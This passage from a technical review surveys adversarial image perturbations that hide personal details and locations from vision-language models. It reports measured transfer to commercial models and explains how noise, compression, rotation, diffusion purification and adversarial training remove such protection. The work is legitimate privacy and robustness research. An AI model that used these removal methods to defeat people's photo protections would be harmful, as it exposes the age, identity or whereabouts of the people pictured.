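In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tested ImageProtector and their own method on such models. They had the models describe 400 photos of people and counted the words that revealed age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. This measures privacy more directly than CLIPScore does, although it depends on a fixed list of words.

Their method, PrivMark, tries to suppress these details while leaving the rest of the description intact. It starts with pairs of answers, such as "a person sitting on a park bench" and a version that adds the person's age, race and eye colour. For each pair, it records the hidden states, which are the vectors inside the language model, and averages the difference. With $H$ for the hidden states, $y^{+}$ for the discreet answer and $y^{-}$ for the revealing one:

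$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[H(x,p,y^{+})-H(x,p,y^{-})\big]$$

The optimisation then looks for a perturbation that shifts the hidden states in the direction $v$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\cos\big(H(x+\delta,p)-H(x,p),\,v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

The full method sums this loss over several layers and penalises shifts in other directions. It uses a second direction for refusing direct questions, such as "What is this person's race?" The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a shift along one causes little shift along the other.

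On the models used to compute the perturbations, ImageProtector removed 45% to 97% of the revealing words, but it also lowered accuracy on general questions about other photos, from 63.1% to 27.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 62.3% to 34.0% on LLaVA-1.5. With PrivMark, accuracy fell less, to 50.0% and 47.6%. PrivMark's best result, removing 85.9% of the revealing words on InternVL3, comes from a perturbation trained only for descriptions. An image's owner doesn't know whether someone will ask a model for a description or ask it a direct question, so the image needs protection against both. In that setting, PrivMark removed 47.8% of the words on LLaVA and made it refuse 53.2% of direct questions.

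Xing and colleagues then gave the same images to commercial models. The table shows the reduction in revealing words with Qwen2.5-VL as the surrogate. The random noise has the same budget as the two perturbations.

| Victim | Random noise | ImageProtector | PrivMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 35.0% |

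Gemini's responses revealed almost as much as before. On Claude, random noise had most of the effect that ImageProtector did. The best result was from PrivMark on Claude, where nearly two thirds of the revealing words remained.

Transfer to an open model was somewhat better. On InternVL3, both methods removed about 43% of the words, compared with 7% for random noise. Perturbations made on LLaVA did almost as well on InternVL3 (41% to 43%), so the related language models of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 probably don't explain the result.

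PrivMark doesn't randomly alter the image during optimisation either. Random crops would be an obvious addition to both methods, since they greatly improved attacks that match an image to a target picture, but the next method gives some reason for caution.

### Protection that depends on the question

*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProAda, which tries to block only private questions about an image, because an image that makes a model refuse everything is useless to people with ordinary questions. The model should reply "Unknown" to "How old is this woman?" but answer "Is there any building?" as it would for the original image.

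ProAda uses two losses. With $p_h$ for a private question, $p_g$ for a general one and $F$ for the VLM:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\,p_h+\delta_t),\,\text{"Unknown"}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\,p_g),\,F(x,\,p_g)\big)$$

The first loss comes from CroPA, the cross-prompt attack, which also perturbs the prompt's vectors to counteract the perturbed image. ProAda adds a simple classifier that checks whether an altered question still counts as private. If it doesn't, ProAda goes back to the previous version. The second loss keeps the answers to general questions unchanged, and ProAda normally applies it once for every nine steps on private questions. In a version that took equal numbers of steps on both kinds of question, ProAda blocked 80.6% of private questions with the classifier and 71.5% without it.

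Bai and colleagues tested 200 photos from 24 categories of private content, such as passports, receipts and tattoos. They wrote ten private questions for each category with GPT-4o's help and took 190 general questions from the CroPA paper. The optimisation used only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones. At 16/255, BLIP-2 replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept its answer to 92.4% of general ones. When trained on the same private questions, CroPA blocked 91.3% but preserved only 55.3% of the general answers.

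Some of this selectivity appears even without training for it. Ordinary multi-prompt training on private questions, with no loss term for general ones, blocked 84.0% of private questions and still preserved 82.0% of general answers. Success also depends on the target reply. "I am sorry" worked 98.5% of the time and "0" worked 99.0%, but "metaphor", one of the best targets in CroPA's tests on another model, worked only 35.5%.

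The results on other models look quite different:

| Victim | Same encoder as BLIP-2 | Private questions with a changed reply | General answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 53.8% | 98.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | 37.3% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 10.4% | 96.8% |

The perturbation had almost no effect on LLaVA, which also explains why the model could still answer the general questions. Bai and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two columns, and ProAda comes first with 63.8%. But an unprotected photo would score about 50% on that measure, because it keeps every general answer and blocks no private question.

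The first column of results is also lenient because it counts any change in the reply as a success. One of the private questions is "Is it a debit or credit card?" If a model answered wrongly before the perturbation and differently after it, the perturbation may have revealed the fact instead of hiding it. Only 9.6% of InstructBLIP's replies were "Unknown".

Bai and colleagues then tried three augmentations to improve transfer to InstructBLIP:

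| Version of ProAda | Changed replies | "Unknown" replies |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| TIM | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks | 44.2% | 0.4% |

All three reduced the number of changed replies, and only DIM raised the number of exact ones, though slightly. Replacing the usual loss with one computed on the language model's raw scores helped more, bringing exact replies to 17.3%. The augmentations may have helped so little because ProAda has to make the image work together with the wording of the question, which depends on the whole model and not just the encoder. Random changes to the image may disrupt that interaction without making it more general. Bai and colleagues didn't try printed words, which improved transfer to InstructBLIP models in the 2024 tests, so their results don't rule out every augmentation.

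Another way to preserve ordinary use is to hide only part of the picture. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) computes a perturbation that hides a region the owner chooses but lets models read the rest. This works better for hiding a document on a desk than the person in a portrait. In tests by Xing and colleagues, where people filled most of each photo, VIP removed at least 98% of the revealing words from the models' descriptions, but the new descriptions had little else in common with the old ones. It also hardly changed how often models refused direct questions, so a model that can't see a person may still guess their age when asked.

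### Protection that the owner can undo

Perturbing a photo damages it slightly, and its owner may want the original back. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloakDiff, which hides the original inside the protected version.

CloakDiff doesn't add noise within a pixel budget. It edits the photo with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise from an image step by step. At each step it nudges the result according to three terms:

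$$-\lambda_1\cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\big\|\bar A_c(x_{\text{adv}})-\bar A_c(x)\big\|\;+\;\lambda_3\,\big\|\bar A_s(x_{\text{adv}})-\bar A_s(x)\big\|$$

The first term makes the edited photo $x_{\text{adv}}$ more similar to an unrelated target picture, as measured by one version of CLIP, $f$, much as AttackVLM does. The second changes the generator's cross-attention $\bar A_c$, which links parts of the picture to words in its caption. The third preserves the self-attention $\bar A_s$, which links parts of the picture to each other, to keep the layout the same.

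A second network then combines the edited photo with the original into a protected image that looks like the edited photo. This network is invertible, so running it backwards on the protected image recovers the original. Recovery needs no other information, so anyone who has the trained network can do it.

The recovery is good but not exact. The published signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical error per colour value of about 1.5 levels out of 255 without compression, 4 after saving as PNG and 8 after saving as JPEG. PNG loses no information, so the extra error there probably comes from rounding the values to whole numbers. An owner who can keep the original file safe doesn't need recovery, so it would be more useful to a photo service that stores only the protected version.

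Lu and colleagues compared the captions that nine open VLMs gave before and after protection, using six measures of similarity on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean the captions changed more. The average of the six ranged from 23 on Flamingo to 53 on BLIP. On LLaVA, CloakDiff averaged 38, AnyAttack 48 and AttackVLM 55, and CloakDiff's images also looked closer to the originals. Captions of two unrelated photos would share some words, so a realistic minimum is above zero. The nine models include Qwen2.5-VL (39) and InternVL3.5 (34), whose encoders differ from CLIP, so this is some evidence that the protection transfers to unseen encoders. Lu and colleagues didn't test commercial models.

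They also asked three of the models to infer personal facts from photos, which shows how much a caption measure can miss. These are the shares of correct answers before and after protection:

| Attribute | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 28% → 14% | 42% → 28% | 32% → 14% |
| Income | 18% → 6% | 34% → 24% | 36% → 15% |
| Education | 21% → 13% | 52% → 36% | 43% → 38% |
| Occupation | 33% → 19% | 39% → 18% | 31% → 7% |
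| Marital status | 18% → 19% | 26% → 16% | 17% → 12% |

Protecting the photos removed most of LLaVA's ability to infer occupation but almost none of its ability to infer education. Lu and colleagues report an average reduction of 45%, although the figures in the table give about 41%. Accuracy on sex is below 50% even for clean photos, so the models must often have declined to answer or given some other reply. A snooper who made them choose between male and female might get more correct answers.

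CloakDiff takes about 19 seconds per image, far less than ImageProtector. It uses a single surrogate and no random crops or other image augmentation. Since cropping helped M-Attack so much, and M-Attack also pulls a photo towards a target picture, CloakDiff would probably improve the most of the methods here from adding random crops.

### Hiding where a photo was taken

The best evidence on commercial models comes from tests of location, where M-Attack's random crops have already served a protective purpose. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, used a variant called M-Attack-U on street photos and asked models where someone had taken them. The table shows how often the models' first answers were correct:

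| Victim | City, clean | City, protected | Country, clean | Country, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 8.8% | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| o3 | 28.6% | 7.5% | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 10.3% | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1% | 4.0% | 89.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.9% | 81.6% | 60.7% |

The perturbation eliminated roughly three quarters or more of the models' correct city answers but left most of their correct country answers. Broad clues such as vegetation, road layout and building style probably survive the perturbation better than a street sign does. Random noise barely changed GPT-5's accuracy on cities (30.6%), so the optimisation clearly mattered there. But noise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on countries to 56.6%, further than M-Attack-U did.

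Whether this protects an image depends on what its owner wants to hide. Someone avoiding a stalker wants to hide the city and street, while a dissident abroad may want to hide the country.

Xu and colleagues' own method, GeoCloak, edits the content of the photo. It asks a model which clues reveal the location, then uses an image generator to remove, replace or add one. Removing a clue often isn't enough, because the model falls back on others. In one example, erasing a luxury shopfront in Columbus, Ohio, didn't change the predicted location, but adding a plaque to a Cuban poet moved it to Florida. GeoCloak matched M-Attack-U on cities for GPT-5 (9.5%) and did better on countries (83.4%). But the owner has to accept a visible falsehood in the photo, and the tested version sends the unprotected original to OpenAI's o3 to find the clues.

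*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) found much weaker protection from M-Attack. M-Attack's protection rate for the metropolitan area was only 8.9% on GPT-5, 10.8% on o3 and 9.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's own method did little better, at 9.8%, 13.7% and 10.6%. It had a clear lead for smaller areas, protecting 32.9% of locations at the census-tract level on GPT-5, compared with 17.6% for M-Attack.

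The size of the photos may explain part of the disagreement. *GeoShield* (2025) reports that the protection from earlier methods dropped sharply as the input grew from 224 to 640 pixels. Phone photos are several times larger. GeoShield's own perturbations remained effective across those sizes. On street photos, where few location guesses were within one kilometre to begin with, they cut the share that close from 7.3% to 1.1% on GPT-4o and from 4.9% to 0.1% on Claude 3.5.

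### Writing that people can read and models can't

An owner who wants to hide a message rather than a scene may not need a perturbation. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested a font that overlays two texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In the example behind the title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

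They made 300 such images, with texts of about four words each, and asked ten people and six commercial models to transcribe them. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often they got the whole text right:

| Image size | Text | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
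| 512 × 512 | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At full size, the models read the text in the outlines and missed the text in the shading. They did so even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and told the model to ignore the outlines, as if looking at a blurred picture. Some models then returned a second text, but they had usually made it up. In a few cases they got several letters right and filled in the rest, so at least part of the shaded text reaches the language model.

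Shrinking the image to 64 pixels blurs away the thin outlines, and all six models then read the hidden shaded letters almost every time. İncidelen and colleagues conclude that models may favour fine detail over coarse shapes when both are present.

Among these methods, this one has the most consistent result on commercial models, and it requires no surrogate, optimisation or augmentation. The outlined text also gives the model something plausible to report, so a snooper may not suspect that anything else is there. But the method protects only text that the owner sets in this font, such as a phone number in a post. It can't hide a face, a street or the writing on a document in a photo.

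## How easily are these perturbations removed?

Random noise of about five levels out of 255 is enough to disable some protective perturbations, and anyone can add it in a fraction of a second. Stronger treatments also remove the perturbations that transfer best to commercial models. A company can use these treatments to defend its model against an attacker's images, and a snooper can use them to strip an owner's protection. Each treatment slightly damages the picture, which lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary photos.

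### The 2024 tests of printed words

Cheng and colleagues list resistance to "some defense methods" among the strengths of typographic augmentation. They tested Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every colour value, and Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. When the target word was "suicide", perturbations made with printed words had an average success rate, over the eight victims that share InstructBLIP's encoder, of 49% without a defence and 47% with either noise or blur.

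Both treatments were extremely weak. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005. If the pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 levels out of 255, while the perturbation could change each value by up to 16 levels, about 12 times as much.

The blur used a window of 3 by 3 pixels and a sigma of 0.1. A Gaussian blur weights a pixel at distance $d$ by:

$$w(d)=e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad w(1)=e^{-1/(2\times 0.1^2)}=e^{-50}\approx 2\times10^{-22}$$

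The blur in this test left the images unchanged because the centre pixel has a weight of 1 and its neighbours contribute practically nothing. A neighbour that differed by the full 255 levels would shift the result by about $5\times10^{-20}$ of a level, which disappears in rounding. With a sigma of 1, the same window would give the centre pixel only about a fifth of the total weight.

The blur test is therefore an accidental repeat of the test without a defence, and should give about the same results. For six of the eight victims the results are close, with averages of 46.9% and 44.6%. But success on InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL fell from 57.8% to 41.5%, and on InstructBLIP-13B from 66.1% to 56.5%. Something other than the blur must have differed between the runs, possibly the prompt, since InstructBLIP is unusually sensitive to it.

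The blurred images are therefore a better baseline for judging the noise than the supposedly untreated ones. The averages are 47.4% with blur and 46.6% with noise, so noise this weak had no measurable effect. Perturbations made without augmentation hardly changed either (13% with blur and 14% with noise). Cheng and colleagues conclude that adding meaning makes perturbations more robust, but the augmentations rank in mostly the same order as they did without a defence. No one has yet tested whether printed words make a perturbation harder to remove.

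### What stronger noise does

Shao and colleagues tested their own method, ImageProtector, against stronger treatments on LLaVA-1.5, the model they had used to compute the perturbations. The table shows how often the model still refused to answer questions about protected photos, and how accurately it answered questions about clean photos after the same treatment.

| Treatment | Refusals, protected photos | Accuracy, clean photos | Extra time per query |
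|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 90% | 92% | None |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | Almost none | About 80% | Not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | Under 20% | 82% | 8.0% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Almost none | 78% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training, three epochs | About 60% | Much lower | None |

The noise is about 5.1 levels, against a perturbation budget of 8. Relative to the budget, it is eight times as strong as the noise in the 2024 test. Cheng and colleagues would have needed a standard deviation of about 0.04 to match that relative strength.

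It isn't obvious why random noise should work at all, because it doesn't cancel the perturbation. Suppose a model simply multiplied each of $N$ colour values by a weight of size $w$ and added up the results. A perturbation can choose every sign so that all its changes push the total the same way, while random changes mostly cancel each other:

$$\text{perturbation: } \epsilon N w\qquad\qquad \text{noise: about } \sigma\sqrt{N}\,w$$

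A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. With $\epsilon=8$ and $\sigma=5.1$, the perturbation would shift the total about 600 times as much as the noise would.

Real VLMs are not linear, and the noise did work, so the refusals probably depend on a precise fit between the perturbation and the model. ImageProtector has to make every piece of a refusal sentence nearly certain, which could make it especially fragile. An owner could try to fix this by using fresh noise as an augmentation at each optimisation step. ImageProtector varies only the questions, so its results don't show how much this would help.

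The accuracy figures come from only 100 image-question pairs, so their standard error is about four percentage points. The treatments clearly reduce accuracy, but the differences between 78%, 80% and 82% could be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy on protected photos, which matters most to the owner. They measured it only on clean photos with the treatment applied. Noise stops the refusals, but the model might then answer wrongly about a protected photo more often than about a clean one, so a snooper's real success rate could be well below 80%.

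### Compression, resizing and rotation

Many websites automatically compress and resize uploaded photos, often before a snooper gets them. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, with heavier rounding for fine patterns because people are less likely to notice the lost detail.

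At quality 75, JPEG's standard table for brightness rounds the strengths of the coarsest patterns to multiples of roughly 5 to 8, and those of the finest to multiples of 50. A perturbation of 16 levels with random signs has a typical strength of 16 in every pattern, so its coarse part mostly survives, while much of its finest part rounds to zero. Perturbations that form large, smooth shapes should therefore withstand JPEG better than grainy ones.

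M-Attack-V2, which pulls random crops of an image towards a target picture, still works after compression. When Zhao and colleagues compressed its images at quality 75, its success rate went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7 and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. AnyAttack succeeded at most 5% of the time after compression, though it had reached 42% on GPT-4o without compression in the team's earlier tests. An owner who wants to protect photos on social media would do better to start from a method like M-Attack-V2 than from AnyAttack.

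Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail. If a program halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a perturbation with random signs loses half its typical strength. A checkerboard of alternating signs disappears, while a smooth blotch that covers the whole block keeps its full strength. Changes in input size weakened several protective methods in the *GeoShield* tests.

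Rotation keeps nearly all the picture's content but moves it relative to the vision encoder's grid. Bai and colleagues tested it on ProAda, which trains a photo to block private questions and allow general ones. These are the shares of private questions to which BLIP-2 still replied "Unknown", and of general questions that still got nearly the same answer as before:

| Treatment | "Unknown" to private questions | General answers kept |
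|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Gaussian filter | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Fewer colour levels | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Brightness change | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Rotation | 62.0% | 79.6% |

Rotation removed far more of the protection than any other treatment, but changed no more of the general answers than the others did. It also worked best against images made with CroPA, the older cross-prompt attack, lowering their rate from 91.3% to 51.8%. An owner who tests a protected photo only against noise and blur could therefore overestimate its protection.

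A reply other than "Unknown" doesn't necessarily reveal the private fact. Bai and colleagues report that after every treatment, all the replies to private questions still differed from those for the original photo. Some of these differences probably come from the treatment itself, which can change the wording of an answer without making it wrong. A count of the replies that correctly state the private fact would be more informative.

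### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure, the defence that cleans an image with an image generator, works in two stages. It first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

As the number of steps $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls and the noise gets stronger. The generator then removes the noise step by step and fills in plausible detail. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the generator should not put it back because ordinary pictures don't contain it.

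The difficulty is choosing $t$. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the generator has to invent parts of the picture. Zhao and colleagues tried two strengths on M-Attack-V2, whose success rates were:

| Victim | No defence | DiffPure, 25 steps | DiffPure, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 56% | 8% |

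If these steps follow the usual 1,000-step schedule, 25 steps add noise of about 12 levels, somewhat below the perturbation budget of 16, and 75 steps add about 31, roughly twice the budget. The attack partly survives the smaller amount of noise but not the larger. A single step on the same schedule would add only about 1.3 levels, which seems too little to explain the ten-point loss of accuracy in the ImageProtector test. The steps in that test were probably larger, so the step counts in the two papers may not be comparable.

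Zhao and colleagues describe the stronger setting as close to regenerating the image. That would be a serious problem for a company whose users ask about small print or medical scans, but the paper doesn't report how either setting affects accuracy on clean photos. An attack counts as successful only if the model's description matches the attacker's target. When an attack fails after 75 steps, the model may have read the original photo correctly, or the generator may have replaced the detail that the owner wanted to hide.

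These results are also for older models. Zhao and colleagues' tests on the GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't include purification.

CloakDiff, which edits photos with a diffusion model, appears to resist purification better. Lu and colleagues tested four treatments on BLIP and LLaVA: reducing the number of colour levels, DiffPure, network compression, and STL, which projects the image onto a simpler representation before the model processes it. They report that the treatments only marginally affected the protection.

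CloakDiff's changes plausibly resist purification because a purifier removes what looks unnatural, and these changes come from the same kind of generator that the purifier uses. But the protection is measured by how much the model's captions change, and a purifier can change captions too. The measurement may therefore overstate how well the photo's private content stays hidden.

CloakDiff also has a weakness that the other methods don't, because its protected photos contain the originals. If the network that recovers them became public, a snooper could use it instead of a purifier. Keeping the network secret would prevent this, but then ordinary users would have to trust a service to protect their photos.

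### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model and leaves the picture alone. In the standard version, which Mądry and colleagues put forward, the inner step finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget and the outer step trains the model to answer correctly anyway. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta,p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

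Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it runs an attack at every training step. Shao and colleagues tested a version that needs less, in which a snooper collects some protected photos and trains on them. They used 50 image-question pairs and trained LLaVA's projector and language model, but not its vision encoder. After three epochs (passes through the training data), LLaVA still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy had dropped considerably.

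The test is too small to show that adversarial training works poorly. A snooper could use a published tool to make thousands of protected photos for training. The test also left the encoder unchanged, so the language model had to work from vectors that the perturbation had already altered, though these may still contain much of the original information.

Training the encoder itself is a more direct approach. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues train a copy of CLIP's encoder, $f$, so that its output for a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's output, $f_0$, for the clean image:

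$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The new encoder imitates the old one, so someone can put it into an existing VLM such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. Training the encoder requires no captions or labels. Schlarmann and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below the 8/255 and 16/255 that most protective methods use. Training with a larger budget would make the encoder more resistant, but would generally also reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

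Later work tries to improve this trade-off with more data. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) starts from image classifiers that were adversarially trained at very large scale, then trains the rest of the VLM around them. Compared with earlier robust encoders, robustness improved on average about twofold for captioning and 1.5-fold for questions about images, and the models still performed well on clean images.

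Perturbations also transfer poorly between families of robust encoders, so a snooper whose robust encoder came from a family that the owner didn't use as a surrogate would benefit from both the encoder's robustness and the difference in family. Once someone publishes such an encoder, the snooper doesn't have to train one or treat each photo separately.

### Companies and snoopers pay different costs

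A company usually doesn't know which pictures carry a perturbation, so it has to process every upload to remove them. If adding noise lowers accuracy by 12 points, all its users get worse answers to stop an attack that few of them will face. This is a strong reason not to use noise or heavy purification by default.

A snooper can add noise only to photos that seem protected, which is especially easy when the protection makes the model refuse. Suppose 1% of a collection of 100,000 photos is protected with ImageProtector. The snooper asks about every photo without noise, then adds noise and asks again only if the model replies "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". This takes about 1,000 extra queries and doesn't change accuracy on the other 99,000 photos.

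Protection that produces a plausible wrong description is harder to deal with in this way, because the snooper has no sign that they should try again. They could ask about each photo before and after treatment and look for large disagreements, but this would double the number of queries. An owner might therefore prefer a wrong description to a refusal.

Attackers can respond to a defence. If a company starts compressing all its incoming images, an attacker can add compression to the augmentations and make a new image whose perturbation survives it. People protecting their own photos can prepare for compression too, but they have to do so before they post them.

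### The argument from the fixed image

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this point about face recognition in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools that people use to alter their photos before posting them. If a company collects the altered photos and trains a face-recognition model on them, the model should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the same person in an ordinary photo. The argument goes as follows:

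1. The owner alters a photo once, then publishes it.
2. Someone copies the photo, and the owner can no longer change that copy.
3. The copy has to fool every model that anyone later uses on it.
4. Whoever holds the copy can wait for a better model, or use the public tool to make altered photos and train a model that resists them.
5. One success is enough to undo the protection of all the photos collected so far.

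Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both options in the fourth step, and both defeated the tools. They also showed that someone with access to a tool can detect the photos it has altered. They reject the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can keep responding to the other, because an updated tool helps only with photos that people haven't posted yet.

Face-recognition cloaks spoil a model's training data, while the perturbations in this report mislead a trained model as it processes the image. In both cases, the owner has to alter the image before the snooper chooses a model, whereas an attacker normally has the advantage of acting after a company has released its model.

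Newer VLMs won't necessarily be better at resisting old perturbations. M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5 much more easily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a snooper can try several models and treatments and keep the most convincing answer. If a photo had a 90% chance of withstanding each of five independent attempts, it would withstand all five only 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but every new model or treatment gives the snooper another chance.

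Glaze, Mist and similar tools add perturbations to artworks to stop image generators from learning to copy an artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tried simple ways around these tools, such as adding noise to the artwork and then running an ordinary upscaling program, which enlarges a picture and cleans up its detail. They asked people to compare the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and concluded that every protection they tested was easy to bypass.

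*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) automates the process. It trains a network on examples from public protection tools to recognise and subtract their perturbations. It detected images altered by Nightshade, another tool for artists, with 99.98% accuracy.

These tools interfere with training an image generator, so the results don't carry over directly to VLMs. But a snooper facing ImageProtector is in much the same position, because its perturbations also come from a published procedure that anyone can use to make training examples for a removal network.

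### Is it enough to make snooping more expensive?

Protection that can be removed may still hinder low-effort bulk analysis, the threat that Shao and colleagues have in mind. If each photo takes more effort to analyse, some snoopers may give up or move on to easier targets, even if a determined one could still get past the protection.

The published running times don't support this very well. One step of DiffPure adds 8% to the time of a query, or 0.16 seconds if the query takes two seconds. ImageProtector takes up to 46 minutes per photo, so the owner can use about 17,000 times as much computing time as the snooper. Adding noise should take even less time than DiffPure.

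Other methods take the owner less time. CloakDiff takes about 19 seconds per photo, and Zhao and colleagues report 22 seconds for M-Attack and 24 seconds for a lighter version of M-Attack-V2. These times are manageable for a few photos, but they are still longer than a typical removal takes.

The loss of accuracy matters more than the computing time. If noise or purification cuts a snooper's accuracy from 92% to about 80%, the results are less useful for something like identity fraud, where mistakes are expensive, but still good enough for advertising profiles or for listing people to investigate further. Accuracy might be lower on photos that carried a perturbation before treatment, which would make the reply stronger, but ImageProtector's tests don't measure this.

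The protection works best against snoopers who don't try to remove it. Many people who collect pictures in bulk probably use a standard program with its default settings, and ImageProtector made the models it was trained on refuse more than 80% of the time. That advantage depends on protection staying rare, because if millions of people protected their photos, the developers of these programs would have a good reason to add a removal step, and snoopers would no longer have to remove the protection themselves.

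How useful a perturbation is also depends on how long the information needs to stay private. Someone who wants to hide where they are this weekend benefits even if a new model can work out the location from the photo next year. A year's delay helps much less with a date of birth, a face or a medical condition, because the snooper can keep the photo and try again.
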